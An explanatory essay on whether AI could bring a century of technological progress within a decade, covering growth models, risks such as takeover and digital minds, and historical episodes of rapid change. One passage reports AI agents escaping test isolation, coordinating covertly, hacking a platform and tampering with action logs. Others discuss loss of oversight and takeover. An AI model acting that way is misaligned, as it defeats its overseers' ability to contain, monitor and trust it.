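# A Century of Progress in a Few Years: Can Society Keep Up?

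## What would a century of progress in a decade mean?

"A century of progress in a decade" describes a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to do most of the work that scientists and engineers do now, and discoveries and inventions that would otherwise have taken about a hundred years arrive in ten or fewer. Much of the rest of life would continue at its present speed. People would still need years to train, legislatures would still meet on a set schedule, and voters would still wait years for the next election. It is uncertain whether this acceleration will happen and how well societies would cope if it did.

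A few terms in this debate are easy to confuse. Compression means that many decades' worth of technological change happens within a few years. In an intelligence explosion, AI greatly accelerates AI progress itself, so that years of advances arrive in months or less. This might produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. In a technology explosion, AI research labour causes a large and sustained increase in the pace of technological progress generally. An intelligence explosion could happen without much of a technology explosion if AI became very good at improving AI but stayed mediocre in other fields such as chemistry.

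Dario Amodei makes one of the two main statements of this idea, a prediction about biology, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei is a former biologist and the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that such AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Few people make these discoveries, and they often come late. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He argues that more talent could find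 such things ten times faster.

Amodei is very sceptical that a century of biology could fit into a single year, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes a minimum amount of time. Even though his essay is about how well AI could turn out, he thinks that even the slower pace is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power that is coming.

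The other statement covers all of technology and focuses on the problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). They focus on what they call grand challenges, developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. They argue that speed adds difficulties of its own, mainly because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, though they do not claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress.

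### The last century, squeezed into ten years

To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the Moon landing in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

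The real Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the deliberations, wrote afterwards that if the group had had to decide within twenty-four hours, it would have taken a quite different course, "filled with far more risks".

Taken literally, though, the thought experiment proves nothing, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. If every process in history ran ten times faster, including thought, speech and sailing, the same events would follow in the same order and nobody would notice. Twenty minutes is too short only for a president who thinks at the ordinary speed. The important case is uneven acceleration, in which some processes, such as software design, speed up greatly while others, such as elections, barely do. Speeding up technology alone is equivalent to slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. MacAskill and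 Moorhouse therefore offer a second version: the century from 1925 to 2025 still lasts a hundred years and produces all the same inventions, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

The second version is the better guide. Faster invention would bring new crises and other new decisions closer together. Officials would have less time between them to learn what the latest invention does, and less chance to correct a rule after seeing it fail. But faster invention would not by itself shorten a missile crisis to 31 hours, since the length of a crisis depends more on ships, messages and nerves than on the rate of discovery.

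People respond slowly partly because of how they think and partly because of the schedules they follow. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its main advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that one possible reason is a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The gap that opens when technology changes faster than the laws and norms that govern it is called the pacing problem, a term Adam Thierer used in the title of a 2018 essay on technology regulation. This gap already exists, and compressing a century of progress into a decade would widen it.

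### How much more research would it take?

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research-relevant output of AI systems grows about 25-fold a year, because the stock of chips available to run AI grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency of the models grows about tenfold. This has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share. They think AI will probably contribute as much as all human researchers together within two decades, a point they call parity. Total research effort would then grow much faster.

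More effort does not buy progress in proportion. Economists speak of a "fishing out" effect: researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further step costs more. Since 1930 the effective number of researchers worldwide has risen about twentyfold while technology has gone on improving at roughly the same rate. There is also a "stepping on toes" effect, because many people working at once duplicate one another. A standard equation from growth economics contains both:

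$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, the left-hand side is its growth rate, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures toe-stepping. At $\lambda = 1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed, and at lower values it less than doubles it. The exponent $\beta$ measures fishing out. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in setting $\lambda$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at 2.4. A "century" then means the improvement that a hundred years would bring if research effort kept growing by 4% a year. In this model, productivity would grow by 1.25% a year and reach about three and a half times its starting level by the end of the century.

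In the paper's estimate, fitting a century of progress into ten years would require multiplying research effort by "600 or more". Making technology advance ten times faster at $\lambda = 0.75$ takes an overnight jump in effort to $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5, times its starting level. Because ideas get harder to find, holding that speed then requires effort to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. Together, the two increases multiply effort by a little over 600.

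The overnight jump is a generous assumption, since the extra researchers then have the whole decade to work. If effort climbs steadily, most of it arrives in the last few years. Let effort normally grow at rate $n$, and at a faster rate $m$ for $T$ years. Solving the growth equation for both paths shows that the fast period delivers a century of progress when

$$1 + \frac{n}{m}\left(e^{\lambda m T} - 1\right) = e^{100\lambda n}$$

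The right-hand side stands for the slow century and the left for the fast period. The exponent $\beta$ drops out because fishing out affects both equally. With $n$ = 4%, $T$ = 10 and $\lambda = 1$, the right-hand side is $e^4$, about 54.6, and the equation balances when $m$ is about 0.68. Effort then roughly doubles every year and ends about 900 times higher than it began. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the right-hand side falls to about 7.4, since the growing workforce also produces less in the slow century. But each extra researcher in the fast period adds so little that $m$ must be about 1.02, and effort must end roughly 27,000 times higher.

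Against these requirements stands a projection. In what MacAskill and Moorhouse call their conservative scenario, AI reaches parity just as training runs stop growing for want of electric power, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the chips available to run AI still double, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Putting that rise into the same formula gives the last column below. (The paper's own simulation, at $\lambda = 0.75$, gives slightly more than 300 years.)

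| Value of $\lambda$ | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade | Growth in effort per year | Progress in a decade from a ten million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 900-fold | 2.0-fold | about 310 years |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | 2.2-fold | about 280 years |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | 2.8-fold | about 220 years |

The figure of 600 is unreliable, because nobody knows $\lambda$ well and halving it multiplies the requirement by thirty. The conclusion is more reliable, since even 27,000 is less than a three-hundredth of ten million. If the argument is wrong, the reason is probably something other than the value of $\lambda$.

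One candidate is the shape of the curve relating research effort to progress. In a note crediting the point to the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a growing number of AI researchers take on the easily shared tasks first, until almost nothing is left except waiting for experiments that must happen one after another. The rate of progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort, so ten million times the effort yields about thirteen times today's rate by the end of the decade. With steady growth, the average over the ten years is about seven times today's rate, or 70 years of progress in ten, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a full century is no longer clear under these assumptions.

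The conservative scenario is also less cautious than its name suggests. It assumes algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year for a decade after training runs have stopped growing. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress has historically depended on ever larger amounts of computing power. If algorithms stopped improving and only the stock of chips kept doubling, effort would rise about a thousandfold, and the formula at $\lambda = 0.75$ would give about 80 years of progress in the decade, which a legislature would find almost as hard to keep up with as a century.

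### How much AI research does AI do now?

These projections start from parity, and the best available measurements cover only AI research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising only at a high level. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, puts the share early that year at about 1%. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, and it measures work rather than progress. If Claude takes over the easier quarter of the tasks and people still have to do the hard ones, research may speed up by much less than one would expect from the figure.

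Google DeepMind's experience points that way, though not conclusively. In October 2026 the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

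Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to become self-sustaining, meaning it would keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or computing power. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The calculation uses the historical relation between computing power and the index, and assumes that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown.

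The actual figure looks lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated the benefit at about fourfold, which averages about 9% per point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high because the engineers very likely overestimated. But the effect has been growing, so the newest systems may be nearer the threshold than the average implies. The researchers call their calibration very rough and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

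A figure below 15% would not rule out a century of progress in a decade either. The 15% threshold concerns AI progress that feeds on itself, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes no such feedback loop. That scenario requires parity, more chips and steady improvement in efficiency. The 9% is relevant to how soon parity might come, and to whether progress afterward would follow the conservative scenario or be much faster.

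### Experiments and slow adoption

The best-known case against compression is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the world over decades, as electricity did. An invention has large effects only after firms have built products on it and organisations have rearranged their work around it, and both steps are limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Early figures on business use fit this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The responses mostly concern systems weaker than those of late 2026, so the survey is better evidence of how slowly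 firms adopt a new tool than of what the tool can do.

A related objection is that experiments take time, however intelligent the researcher. Cells grow at their own rate, and trials of new drugs on people can take years. Hendrik Luuk (2026) simulated this in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In the simulation, a researcher chooses hypotheses to test, and greater intelligence raises the chance of choosing well, but every test takes a fixed time. A researcher who always chose well needed about 9 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and about 900 when each took a hundred. Greater intelligence can eliminate wasted tests but can't shorten the necessary ones. However, this minimum time follows from the simulation's design, because the researcher tests one hypothesis at a time, while a large research programme could test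 many at once.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would hold progress back, so they raise the required effort to 10,000-fold. That looks too low. In one of their notes, thinking makes up 70% of the input to research, and physical work and equipment make up the other 30%. If the physical part stays at today's level, the steady-growth calculation requires roughly an 80,000-fold increase. A ten-million-fold increase would still be far more than enough. But the equation behind the 80,000 figure assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, though in ever larger amounts, and the objectors deny that it can.

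Their better reply is that abundant thinking would let researchers learn more from experiments. If laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most informative experiment and analyzing its data. Researchers could also run many experiments in parallel, reanalyze old results, and use simulations where they are good enough, as they may be in materials science. Amodei makes a similar argument for biology. He argues that many biological discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time, and that intelligence can find ways around some obstacles, for instance by learning from cell cultures what now takes experiments on live animals. He still expects the obstacles to dominate at first. Nobody has tested how much experimental work such substitutes can replace, and the answer surely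 differs from field to field.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could arrive even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. Mathematics, where AI has already proved famous conjectures, may be an early sign of this. The arithmetic is sound, but it changes what "a century of progress" means. Such a decade would be very different from a sped-up twentieth century, which brought advances across many fields, including antibiotics, jet engines and computers.

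The reply is weaker on adoption. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that a fixed lag of a few years between research and its results would delay the fast decade, but say it would not cancel it. That holds if the lag is fixed, but if every hospital, builder and ministry needs years to adjust to each new invention, a hundred years of inventions could pile up faster than anyone puts them to use. This problem doesn't show up in their model, because it measures technology by the productivity of the whole economy and takes its numbers from a century in which ideas had time to spread. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that daily life would go through a century's worth of change in ten years. It is less reassuring about inventions that need only one user, such as a company, a laboratory or an army.

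## Which problems would arrive, and in what order?

Inventions that need only one user would probably cause the first serious problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse name ten grand challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They discuss when some of these would arise but do not grade them by whether mistakes could be undone, so the last column below is mostly inference from their descriptions.

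| Challenge | What speed adds | Before superintelligence? | Could mistakes be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Less time to notice misaligned systems before they become too capable to control | The danger builds up beforehand | No |
| Destructive technologies | Weapons may arrive before defences and treaties | Yes, for many of them | Not after mass deaths |
| Concentration of power | A short lead in AI can become a large lead in wealth or force | Yes | Rarely, once one group controls both the AI and the army |
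| Value lock-in | Leaders may fix rules that nobody has had time to test | Some decisions, though the strongest tools come later | Hardly ever |
| Digital minds | Companies may create vast numbers of AIs before anyone knows whether they can suffer | Yes, for the first laws | Laws can change, but past suffering stays |
| Space governance | A few years' lead may decide who owns key resources | The rules, yes; large industry, probably not | Probably near Earth, perhaps never among the stars |
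| New competitive pressures | Caution costs more when rivals grow quickly | Yes | Only if rivals also slow down |
| Epistemic disruption (AI's effects on how people learn what is true) | Claims multiply faster than people can check them | Yes | Mostly, though trust returns slowly |
| Sharing abundance | Fortunes grow before tax and ownership rules adjust | The first gains, yes | Yes, while those who lose out still have political power |
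| Unknown unknowns | Less time between a discovery and the decisions it forces | Some of them | Nobody can say |

MacAskill and Moorhouse give no dates, but they argue that some problems would arrive before others. They expect that people could seize power with AI's help before AI could seize it alone, because a takeover is easier when the AI is assisting someone who already has some power. AI that damages public debate may come before AI that can help manage the damage. Nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's own preferences would probably come late.

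Much of this order follows from what each development physically requires. Persuasion and hacking need only computers, an engineered pathogen needs a laboratory, huge drone armies need factories, and asteroid mining needs an industry in space. The most physically demanding developments depend on what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories and more robots, and physical output doubles every few years or even months. Without an industrial explosion, large-scale mining in space stays far off, but the problems that need only software still arrive.

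Chan and colleagues give a shorter list of three ways they think an intelligence explosion would make advanced AI more dangerous: capabilities could outpace society's ability to adapt, people could lose oversight of AI systems, and checks on power could erode. The list is grouped by cause more than by subject, so the first item covers cyberattacks, engineered viruses and lost jobs. They say people could lose oversight because, as AI takes over AI research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also corrupt its own successors.

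Oversight has already failed on a small scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take cybersecurity tests in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

The shorter list requires fewer assumptions about the world. Chan and colleagues allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. If it didn't, their three risks would mostly remain, but the race for asteroids would not.

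### The standing of digital minds

AI systems that act on their own raise practical legal questions, whether or not they have feelings. Someone has to be liable when one causes harm, and courts need a way to trace its actions to the person who started it. It is also unclear whether a country must hand over a rogue system that enters from another country.

The moral standing of AIs is a harder problem because nobody knows what makes a being conscious. Companies may therefore create enormous numbers of AIs without knowing whether any of them can suffer. Familiar ideas about death and individual interests also stop applying. An operator can restore an AI from a saved copy with its memories intact, and a thousand near-identical copies may have a thousand sets of interests or something closer to one.

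Asking the AIs will not settle the matter, because companies have reasons to shape the answer in either direction. Customers want companions and assistants that seem to have feelings, while owners benefit from AIs that like to serve and deny having any claim to rights, and training can produce both kinds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which farmers breed for fast growth and raise in vast numbers.

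Voting shows how badly human rules can fit AIs. If AIs have moral standing, they would seem to deserve some political representation, and the obvious rule is "one AI instance, one vote", where an instance is one running copy of a system. Equal votes work among people partly because a new voter takes about eighteen years to grow up, but an AI can copy itself as fast as chips become available. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert AI researchers at today's running costs, the chips of one leading company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Once research is fully automated, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply that workforce a hundredfold within months or years. If each of these researchers had a vote, one company's AIs could outnumber the voters in any American presidential election so far. Copies of one system would also tend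 to vote alike, so power would go to whichever AI copied itself fastest, or to whoever owned the computers.

Related voting rules have similar problems. Giving each distinct model one vote would reward making slight variations on a model. Reserving a fixed number of seats for all AIs would prevent them as a group from gaining seats through copying, but someone would still have to choose the number and decide how AIs share the seats.

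MacAskill and Moorhouse see more promise in giving AIs rights such as owning property, making contracts and suing people who cause harm. They also suggest a right to leave their circumstances permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded, and a requirement that sentient AIs be able to state their interests accurately. These proposals only partly answer the question of how people and trillions of AIs should live together. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, "I have no clue what that good society looks like".

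Wrongly denying AIs protection and wrongly giving them votes would both be harmful, but the second mistake would be harder to correct. A legislature could grant protection later, after much suffering, but it might never be able to take the votes back, because the AIs would have a say in the decision. That is a reason to work on welfare protections first.

### Claims beyond Earth

MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that a country or company with a temporary lead could claim so much of the energy and materials in space that rivals would never catch up. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and many materials that are scarce here are far more abundant in asteroids. They cite Russia as a precedent. It grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire fifty times larger by 1900, partly because of better military technology, and the modern Russian state still draws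 much of its power from that territory. In space, the leader might not need to fight anyone or make anyone poorer, so other countries could be slow to object.

More recent work by Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse makes permanent dominance look less likely. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* is listed among the research of Forethought, the organisation where MacAskill works. A leader could occupy the best orbits and lunar sites, or use force, for example by shooting down rivals' rockets at launch. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse think there is about an 85% chance that growth in space would give the leader a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it would make a decisive strategic advantage possible. Both numbers are judgements about a situation with no close precedent, but even 5% is a lot for an outcome that the losers could not reverse.

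The case for permanence is stronger for other stars. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light takes at least $5.5 \times 10^{17}$ joules, roughly what humanity uses in nine hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine ten billion such probes, about one for every galaxy within reach. Launching them all would take some ten million years of humanity's present energy use, but only about 14 seconds of the Sun's whole output. A mass launch would therefore have to wait for solar collectors on an immense scale, but could then happen quickly. If settlers could also defend a star system more easily than newcomers could attack it, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, whoever arrived first would keep what they took.

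The best time to agree on rules comes much earlier. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027 and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They suggest requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. Limits on resource claims could be set to take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Such rules are easy to accept now because hardly anyone would have to give anything up.

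Rivalry has already begun closer to Earth. Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, did not want China to reach the Moon's south pole first and say "this is ours, stay out", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Race for the stars needs to have rules*. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that competition, or even just confusion about liability, could lead to an arms race in anti-satellite weapons.

### Remedies that collide

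Working on only one of these problems can make another worse. Some people favour merging the most advanced AI work into a single national project, so that competing companies no longer have a reason to cut corners on safety. But the people running that project would control the most powerful technology in the country, with no domestic rival to check them. The project might also do little about racing between countries. Legal powers to slow AI research carry a similar danger. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly drafted rules to hold back every company except a favoured one. Surveillance could expose people making a pathogen or plotting a coup, but it could also help a dictator find dissidents.

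Rights for AI systems have the same double effect. An AI that can own property and pursue its goals openly has less reason to deceive people or seize power. But developers now make AI safer partly by retraining it to change its goals and testing it in invented situations, and strong rights might forbid some of this. Rights would also give a misaligned AI money and legal standing that it could use to gain more power.

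A narrower arrangement might keep some of the benefit. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, another paper on Forethought's page, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to prefer a likely, modest payment to a small chance of successful rebellion. People could then pay even a misaligned AI to cooperate. The AI would presumably need some right to own things, but that is a much smaller right than a vote. However, the plan means choosing a mind's preferences to suit its makers, and the ethics of that are unsettled.

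Proposals for space run into the same difficulty. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, describes how unregulated settlers might waste energy in a race for resources or cause galaxy-scale disasters. Delaney and Taylor would put a superintelligent guardian on every probe to enforce a narrow universal code. They acknowledge that this could lock the code in, and that identical guardians might all fail in the same way.

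### Could anyone have written such a list in 1925?

Much of this sounds like science fiction, but some people in the 1920s anticipated the coming century's problems surprisingly well. In *Shall we all commit suicide?*, Churchill (1924) speculated about a hugely powerful bomb "no bigger than an orange", pilotless aircraft, and chemical and biological weapons. When he republished the article in *Thoughts and Adventures* (1932), he insisted that he meant it "in deadly earnest". The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), expected England to run on wind power, with hydrogen storing energy for calm days. He also foresaw in vitro fertilisation and imagined artificial wombs (University of Birmingham, *Ectogenesis*).

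The details were less reliable. Haldane doubted that nuclear energy would ever be profitable, although he suggested in the same book that a new star might be a world its inhabitants had blown up in a nuclear experiment. He wanted wind power because coal would run out, not because of a warming climate. Dates were also unreliable. In *Anticipations* (1901), H. G. Wells expected ridicule for suggesting that aircraft would be useful in war by 1950, but armies were using them by 1914. Still, about 80% of the book's predictions were at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*.

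Picking out famous successes flatters the period. Haldane's book launched a series that ran to over 100 volumes by 1931, as Saunders recounts in *To-Day and To-Morrow*, and some of those were bound to look prescient. A better test counts the failures as well. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to score three leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, whom he had not selected for accuracy. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored their stories. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports these results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, leaving out ambiguous cases:

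| Writer | Right | Wrong | Share right | Right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

It is hard to say whether 44% overall is good. It would be poor for yes-or-no guesses, but some of the correct predictions were specific. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that a crewed expedition would be in preparation. Karnofsky, who was defending long-range forecasts about AI, considers the record fine.

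Dan Luu is much harsher about a different group, taken from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu gives Ray Kurzweil an accuracy score of 7%, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Such scores depend heavily on which predictions the scorer picks. Karnofsky cites another assessment, in which Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were right about as often as wrong. Luu's explanation may be more useful than the percentages. The worst forecasters applied one big idea, often exponential progress, to every subject, while the better ones knew a field deeply. This weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for a fast decade, which extrapolates exponential trends. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, do not share many of his views. Both points cast more doubt on the expected speed than on the list of problems, since copied voters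 would be a problem whenever they appeared.

A careful list from 1925 could thus have included terrible new weapons, machines displacing workers and control over human reproduction, though probably with the wrong dates. It would also have had large gaps. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many of the century's major challenges were far from foreseeable, so they leave room for unknown unknowns. A list with false alarms can still be useful if the preparations require few resources. But naming a danger does not mean that anyone will deal with it. Churchill ended his 1924 article by stressing the importance of the League of Nations, which was supposed to prevent another great war. In 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs, and no international agreement existed to control such weapons.

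## How did societies cope with rapid change in the past?

Several countries have changed very quickly, though none has gone through a century of technological progress in a decade. Their experience is the best available evidence on how institutions and people cope. Four especially useful cases are Japan in the Meiji era (1868 to 1912), South Korea from the 1960s to the 1990s, Russia and Poland after communism, and the United States in the Second World War. Different things changed quickly in each. Japan's government changed much faster than its economy, while South Korea's economy grew faster than its public services. Russia dismantled old institutions before new ones worked. The United States sped up arms production for a few years and then stopped.

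Growth in income per head is a rough way to compare how fast societies changed. The table below uses estimates from the Maddison Project, an international group of scholars. It compares each country's growth with the British and American averages from 1870 to 2018, which were 1.3% and 1.7% a year. A country that achieved a century of such growth in a decade would score ten.

| Case | Growth in income per head, per year | Years of British growth in one year | Years of American growth in one year |
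|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1870–1913 | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| South Korea, 1960–1995 | 7.4% | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Poland, 1995–2018 | 4.8% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Russia, 1995–2018 | 4.7% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| United States, 1939–1944 | about 7.6% | 5.8 | 4.4 |

The American wartime figure comes from national output, adjusted for population growth. The Japanese figure is the least certain because no official statistics fully cover national income before 1900, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*. South Korea's growth looks even faster when measured by income levels. In 35 years, its income rose from roughly Britain's level in 1660 to Britain's level in 1973, so each Korean year matched about nine British years. But Britain grew very slowly for much of that time, so four to six is a fairer estimate.

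### Meiji Japan

In January 1868 a group of samurai, members of the hereditary warrior class, overthrew the military government that had ruled Japan since the early 1600s and began governing in the emperor's name. In 1871 they replaced the lords' domains with prefectures under central control. They introduced compulsory schooling in 1872. By the end of 1873, within six years of taking power, they had also introduced conscription, a new land tax and private ownership of land.

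Samurai lost their special status and later their stipends, and some rebelled, most seriously in 1877. Farmers resented losing their sons to the army and their children's labour to the schools. In the spring of 1873 hundreds of thousands of people rioted across at least ten prefectures. They destroyed government offices and new schools, and murdered members of an outcast group that the government had just emancipated. The authorities arrested more than 60,000 people.

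The economy changed much more slowly. *How did Japan catch-up with the West* (Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu, 2025) puts Japanese income per head at about 30% of the British level in 1874 and 33% in 1909. Japan fell further behind the United States, from 41% of its income per head to 29%. Farming employed more than 60% of Japanese workers in 1890 and still employed more than 40% in 1955. Low pay helped Japanese factories win export markets. In 1901 an industrial worker in Japan produced about 17% as much as one in Britain and earned about 11% as much.

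Meiji Japan is therefore good evidence that a determined government can rebuild its institutions in a few years, but weak evidence about coping with fast technological change. Japan also had the advantage of being able to study foreign armies and schools that already worked, and it brought in French, British and later German help to modernise its armed forces. It was also less poor than historians once thought. According to the revised figures that Broadberry and colleagues use, Japan was 34% richer in 1874 than older estimates suggested, or about as rich as Portugal.

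### South Korea and "compressed modernity"

South Korea's income per head rose about twelvefold between 1960 and 1995, growth that *East Asia’s Miracle*, a textbook account, calls unprecedented. But Korea had begun to industrialize earlier, under Japanese colonial rule. Cha and Kim (2011), in *Korea's first industrial revolution, 1911–1940*, estimate that output per head grew 2.3% a year in that period, while farming and other primary production shrank from 69% to 42% of the economy. On the Maddison Project's figures, income in 1960 was still about a quarter below its 1937 level, so some of the later growth was recovery.

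South Korea's political order changed later than its economy. *Innovation–Development Detour in South Korea* (Lee, 2024) argues that the country built up its industrial abilities under authoritarian rule, and that the resulting growth later brought democracy. Before then, workers and dissidents had little say.

The sociologist Chang Kyung-Sup calls the outcome "compressed modernity" and divides it into two parts. In condensation, a transition that took other countries much longer happens within a few decades. In compression, ways of life from different eras and places are crowded together, so that traditional, modern and postmodern habits conflict in the same society. A family might include a grandmother who planted rice by hand and a grandson who designs computer chips, with very different ideas about what they owe each other.

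SNU Contemporary Korean Studies' *Compressed Modernity and Its Risks* (2025) summarises a lecture by Chang on the drawbacks of South Korea's rapid growth. The country put its effort into production and neglected what it takes to raise and care for people. Families filled in for underdeveloped public institutions, a pattern Chang calls "infrastructural familialism". Many people, especially women, came to live more separate lives without embracing individualism. Chang argues that the arrangements that made rapid growth possible now pass instability and inequality from one generation to the next, though he thinks the strain can also prompt renewal.

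The theory describes South Korea well, but it is hard to test because so much changed at once. Italy and Spain industrialised more slowly, yet they also have very low birth rates and rely heavily on families. A government in less of a hurry might also have chosen to spend little on welfare. Chang's point about timing is more convincing. Some of the problems appeared a generation after the growth, so anyone judging the country after its first decade of fast growth would have missed them.

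### Russia and Poland after communism

Communist rule ended in Poland in 1989 and in Russia in 1991. Both countries had to replace central planning, one-party rule and much of state ownership. Both also freed most prices almost overnight, Poland in 1990 and Russia in 1992, but the results were very different.

Poland had a sharp recession but regained its 1989 output by about 1996. Russia's output kept falling until 1998, for a total loss of around two-fifths. The Maddison Project estimates that Russian income per head in 1995 was 18% below its 1973 level, while Polish income per head was 11% above its own. The two countries then grew at almost the same rate until 2018, so Russia recovered from the collapse but did not regain its earlier position relative to Poland.

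Male life expectancy in Russia fell to 57.4 years in 1994, the lowest on record there, according to *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia*. In Poland it dipped to about 66 in 1991 and had reached nearly 70 by 2000. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* estimates that there were 7 million extra premature deaths in the former Soviet states between 1990 and 1995, including 4 million in Russia. Russians' average life satisfaction in the World Values Survey also fell, from about 5.4 out of 10 in 1990 to about 4.5 in 1995, while the Polish average stayed above 6.

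Poland also reformed quickly, so speed alone cannot explain the contrast with Russia. But Poland privatised its large state firms gradually, while Russia transferred much of its industry to private owners within a few years. A cross-national study by David Stuckler and colleagues linked very fast, extensive privatisation to higher death rates among working-age men, with unemployment as a likely cause. Soviet firms had kept workers they did not need, which gave people some security. Poland could also adapt its laws to those of the European Union, which it hoped to join.

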